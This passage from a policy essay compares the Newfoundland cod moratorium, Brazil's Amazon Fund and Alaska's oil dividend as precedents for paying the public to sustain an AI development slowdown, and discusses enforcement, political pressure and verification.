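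The end of the moratorium is more relevant to a slowdown. In October 2023, the department adopted a new model of the stock and a lower danger threshold. *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery*, by the conservation group Oceana Canada, says the threshold fell from about 790,000 tonnes of spawning fish to 260,000, which moved the stock out of the "critical zone" with no increase in fish. The following May, department staff advised keeping the moratorium. Political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory," according to a briefing note described in National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. In June, the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, reopened the fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

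Fisheries and Oceans Canada defended its decision in a *Question Period Note* (2024), saying that it had weighed the science alongside the needs of coastal communities and that Canada already allowed commercial fishing of other stocks in the same condition. The cod have done well so far. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and gives a 70% chance that it is now in the healthy zone. The department acknowledges that revised thresholds account for part of the stock's apparent improvement. The quota for 2026 is 59,000 tonnes.

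Three decades after the moratorium began, the union that had asked for larger quotas went to court to stop the reopening. The union was the best-organized group the moratorium had affected, and its dispute was over who would get the fish. It objected that the government had let large offshore boats back in, breaking an old promise to reserve the first 115,000 tonnes for inshore crews. A federal court ruled against it in October 2024.

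A slowdown that ends when AI is "safe enough" would be open to the same pressure. Officials could have good scientific reasons to revise the safety test, just as the fisheries department had new data, and still revise it when politicians most wanted it changed.

### The Amazon Fund

Canada paid people whether or not the cod recovered, while Norway paid Brazil only for results. Brazil created the Amazon Fund in 2008 to raise money for reducing deforestation, and Norway supplied more than 90% of the money, about $1.2 billion by 2018. The limits on clearing came from ordinary Brazilian law, which lets most landowners in the rainforest clear no more than a fifth of their property, but they were difficult to enforce.

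Brazil measured its results in carbon. Each year, it compared the area of forest cleared with the average for an earlier ten-year period and put a price of $5 on each ton of carbon dioxide saved. In the fund's first years, the formula was

R = 5 × 367 × (A₀ − A)

where R is the result in dollars, A₀ is the earlier average in hectares, A is the area cleared that year, and 367 is the number of tons of carbon dioxide assumed for each hectare. People cleared about 7,500 square kilometers in 2009, compared with an average of 19,600 between 1996 and 2005. The difference, 1.21 million hectares, was worth about $2.2 billion. That was the most Brazil could raise for the year, and donors paid only a fraction of it. Brazil updated the average every five years, so success made later payments harder to earn.

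Brazil's national development bank spent Norway's money on projects such as fire brigades, equipment for environmental inspectors, land registers and support for Indigenous groups. None of it went to ranchers for leaving trees standing, or to voters. Even if Brazil had divided the money equally among its people, each would have received only about 60 cents a year.

The arrangement behind Brazil's Amazon Fund held for ten years. Jair Bolsonaro, who had campaigned against environmental fines, became president in January 2019, and his government dissolved the two committees that ran the fund. Norway suspended its payments that August. About 3 billion reais, more than $500 million, sat in the fund with no new projects to spend it on.

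Brazil's space research institute measures clearing by satellite. Its annual figures, which run from August to July, show how little deforestation followed the payments.

| Year | Forest cleared (square kilometers) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 | Brazil begins its crackdown |
| 2008 | 12,900 | Brazil creates the fund |
| 2012 | 4,600 | Lowest point, with Norway paying |
| 2018 | 7,500 | Last full year before the freeze |
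| 2019 | 10,100 | The government dissolves the committees |
| 2021 | 13,000 | Highest point during the freeze |
| 2023 | 9,100 | The fund restarts |
| 2025 | 5,800 | Second full year after the restart |

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon followed Brazil's elections more closely than Norway's payments. It had already fallen by more than half before Norway paid anything, after Brazil introduced satellite alerts, created protected areas and restricted farm loans. It rose by about 60% between 2012 and 2018, while Norway was still paying. It rose further while the payments were frozen, but Bolsonaro's government was weakening enforcement at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures how much the lost payments mattered.

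The governors of the Amazon states objected to losing the fund in 2019 and offered to deal with donors directly. Opposition parties sued, and in November 2022 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to restart the fund. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva did so on his first day in office, January 1, 2023. Norway resumed its donations, and new donors joined, including the United Kingdom and the United States. The fund's defenders had saved it, but the Amazon lost more than 40,000 square kilometers of forest during the four years of Bolsonaro's presidency.

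Norway paid only for results, so it did not pay for failure, but it had no leverage over a president who did not want the money. An international fund that rewarded countries for restraining AI would have the same limit, and a new leader who expected to gain from racing would have far more reason to abandon restraint than that president had.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil proceeds, which rewards extraction. The state restrained its own spending rather than drilling. In 1976, as oil companies prepared to start pumping from Prudhoe Bay, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of Alaska's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and other assets around the world. Legislators may spend its earnings but not its principal.

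Since 1982, the state has sent part of those earnings each year to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. Under the formula in state law, the payment is

D = ½ × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅) / N

where Y₁ to Y₅ are the fund's net income in each of the last five years and N is the number of recipients. If the fund earned $4 billion every year and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive about $3,300. The five-year total smooths the payment. If income halved in one year, the dividend would fall by only 10%, though it would stay lower for five years.

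Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would produce the loyalty that policy feedback describes. He reasoned that politicians would always be tempted to spend the savings, and that people who got a check every year would stop them.

By 1999, oil had fallen to around $10 a barrel, and Alaska, which has no state income tax, was running a large deficit. Officials held an advisory vote on using some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends. About 83% of voters said no, and officials dropped the plan.

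The state kept paying the full dividend for another 17 years. In 2016, with oil prices low again, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the dividend's funding, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not bind the legislature, which had to approve the money each year. Walker dropped out of the 2018 race, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full amount. Legislators have still paid less than the formula amount in most years, including $1,000 in 2025. The dividend was very popular, but it shrank once paying it meant cutting schools or raising taxes.

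The evidence on whether the dividend makes Alaskans favor drilling is indirect. Alaskans have supported oil development since before the first dividend check, and voters in Wyoming and North Dakota support it without a dividend. The Gwich'in, who hunt caribou that calve in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, have campaigned against drilling there since 1988, while many Iñupiat leaders on Alaska's northern coast favor it. Both groups receive the same state dividend, but the northern communities also tax oil property and own a corporation with oil income, and this local money seems to explain the difference.

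The vote on a 2020 ballot measure supports the same conclusion. The measure would have raised taxes on the state's largest oil fields, leaving legislators more money for dividends, so voters who cared only about the size of their dividend had a reason to support it. About 58% voted against it, after a campaign in which oil companies warned of lost investment and jobs.

The formula itself gives recipients little reason to care how much oil the state pumps this year. If drilling stopped and the fund missed $400 million in royalties, it would earn $20 million less a year at a 5% return, and the formula would eventually cut each person's dividend by about $17. A halt would do more harm through the state budget, which depends on oil and draws on the same fund earnings as the dividend, but few voters would connect that to their checks.

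Alaskans therefore seem to defend the check much more than the drilling that first paid for it. A similarly broad fund for AI gains would probably not make voters support faster AI development, but it would not make them support a slowdown either.

### Where the money came from and what it was for

| | Source of the money | What the payment depended on | Could recipients see what it was for? |
|---|---|---|---|
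| Yasuní | Foreign donors | The oil staying in the ground | The government could, but voters would have received no payment |
| Newfoundland cod | Canadian taxpayers | Past work in the fishery and, at first, retraining | Yes, everyone knew why the checks came |
| Amazon Fund | Mostly Norway | Less deforestation than the earlier average | Project staff and state governments could, but most voters could not |
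| Alaska | Returns on saved oil money | Living in the state | They could see the check, but current drilling barely affects it |

The source of the money affected how long the payments lasted. Foreign donors gave Ecuador almost nothing and stopped paying Brazil after its president changed. Canada's taxpayer-funded program paid much more but ran short of money within two years. Alaska's fund has paid every year since 1982 because it no longer needs new money. An AI fund could also last if a government had time to build it up first.

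Conditions were hard to enforce whenever the recipients needed the money. Canada gave up its retraining rule because cutting off families in villages with no other work was harder than paying them. Norway could enforce its condition because the government it was paying could do without the money. The condition on a dividend tied to a slowdown would be easier to enforce, since Congress would only have to stop sending the checks, but a Congress that ended the slowdown could also choose to keep sending them.

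Knowing the purpose of a payment was not enough either. Newfoundland's fishers knew exactly why they were being paid, but the checks only replaced their income, and they still wanted to fish. Alaskans know that their dividend began with oil, but that does little to help them decide whether to drill more.

None of the four gave ordinary voters a regular payment that would stop if they ended the restraint, so these cases cannot show whether a dividend tied to a slowdown would work. Newfoundland and Alaska do show, in different ways, that people can organize around a payment without defending the policy behind it.

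### What does not carry over to AI

If Ecuador leaves its oil in the ground, it gives up some income, but nobody else can pump the oil, and Ecuadorians can change their minds in 20 years. AI capabilities are not tied to a place, so if the United States declines to build a system, a Chinese laboratory may build it, and Americans may never recover the lead they gave up.

The cod moratorium came closest to this problem, because some fish swim past the 200-mile limit of Canada's waters, where foreign boats can catch them. Canada dealt with that through enforcement rather than payments. In 1995, its patrol boats fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, and seized it in a dispute over turbot, another overfished species. Canada and the European Union then agreed on stricter inspections. Rival countries would have to settle a similar dispute over AI by treaty.

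Compliance is also much easier to check for a resource moratorium than for an AI slowdown. Satellites photograph the Amazon every few days, and campaigners can count Ecuador's wells. Inspectors would need access to data centers and chip records to find a secret training run. Even a public, countable violation can continue for years, as in Ecuador.

A slowdown would also differ from the cod moratorium in that the temptation to end it would grow each year, along with the gain from starting again. For most of the moratorium, there were too few fish to make reopening worthwhile.

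An AI slowdown differs from the cod closure in two ways that favor the slowdown. The closed fishery earned almost nothing from cod, whereas AI companies could keep selling existing models and so keep funding a dividend. The cod closure also hurt villages that had little else to live on, while the losses from slower AI would be spread thinly across a rich country, so fewer people would have a reason to organize against the slowdown.

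A resource moratorium can also survive a good deal of cheating. Canadian boats landed around 10,000 tonnes of cod in most of the moratorium's last years, and the stock survived. Brazil lost more forest in 2021 than in any year since 2006, but later reduced clearing again. A slowdown meant to prevent superintelligence from escaping control can tolerate much less cheating, because one developer who secretly trained such a system could cause the disaster that everyone else had held back to avoid.
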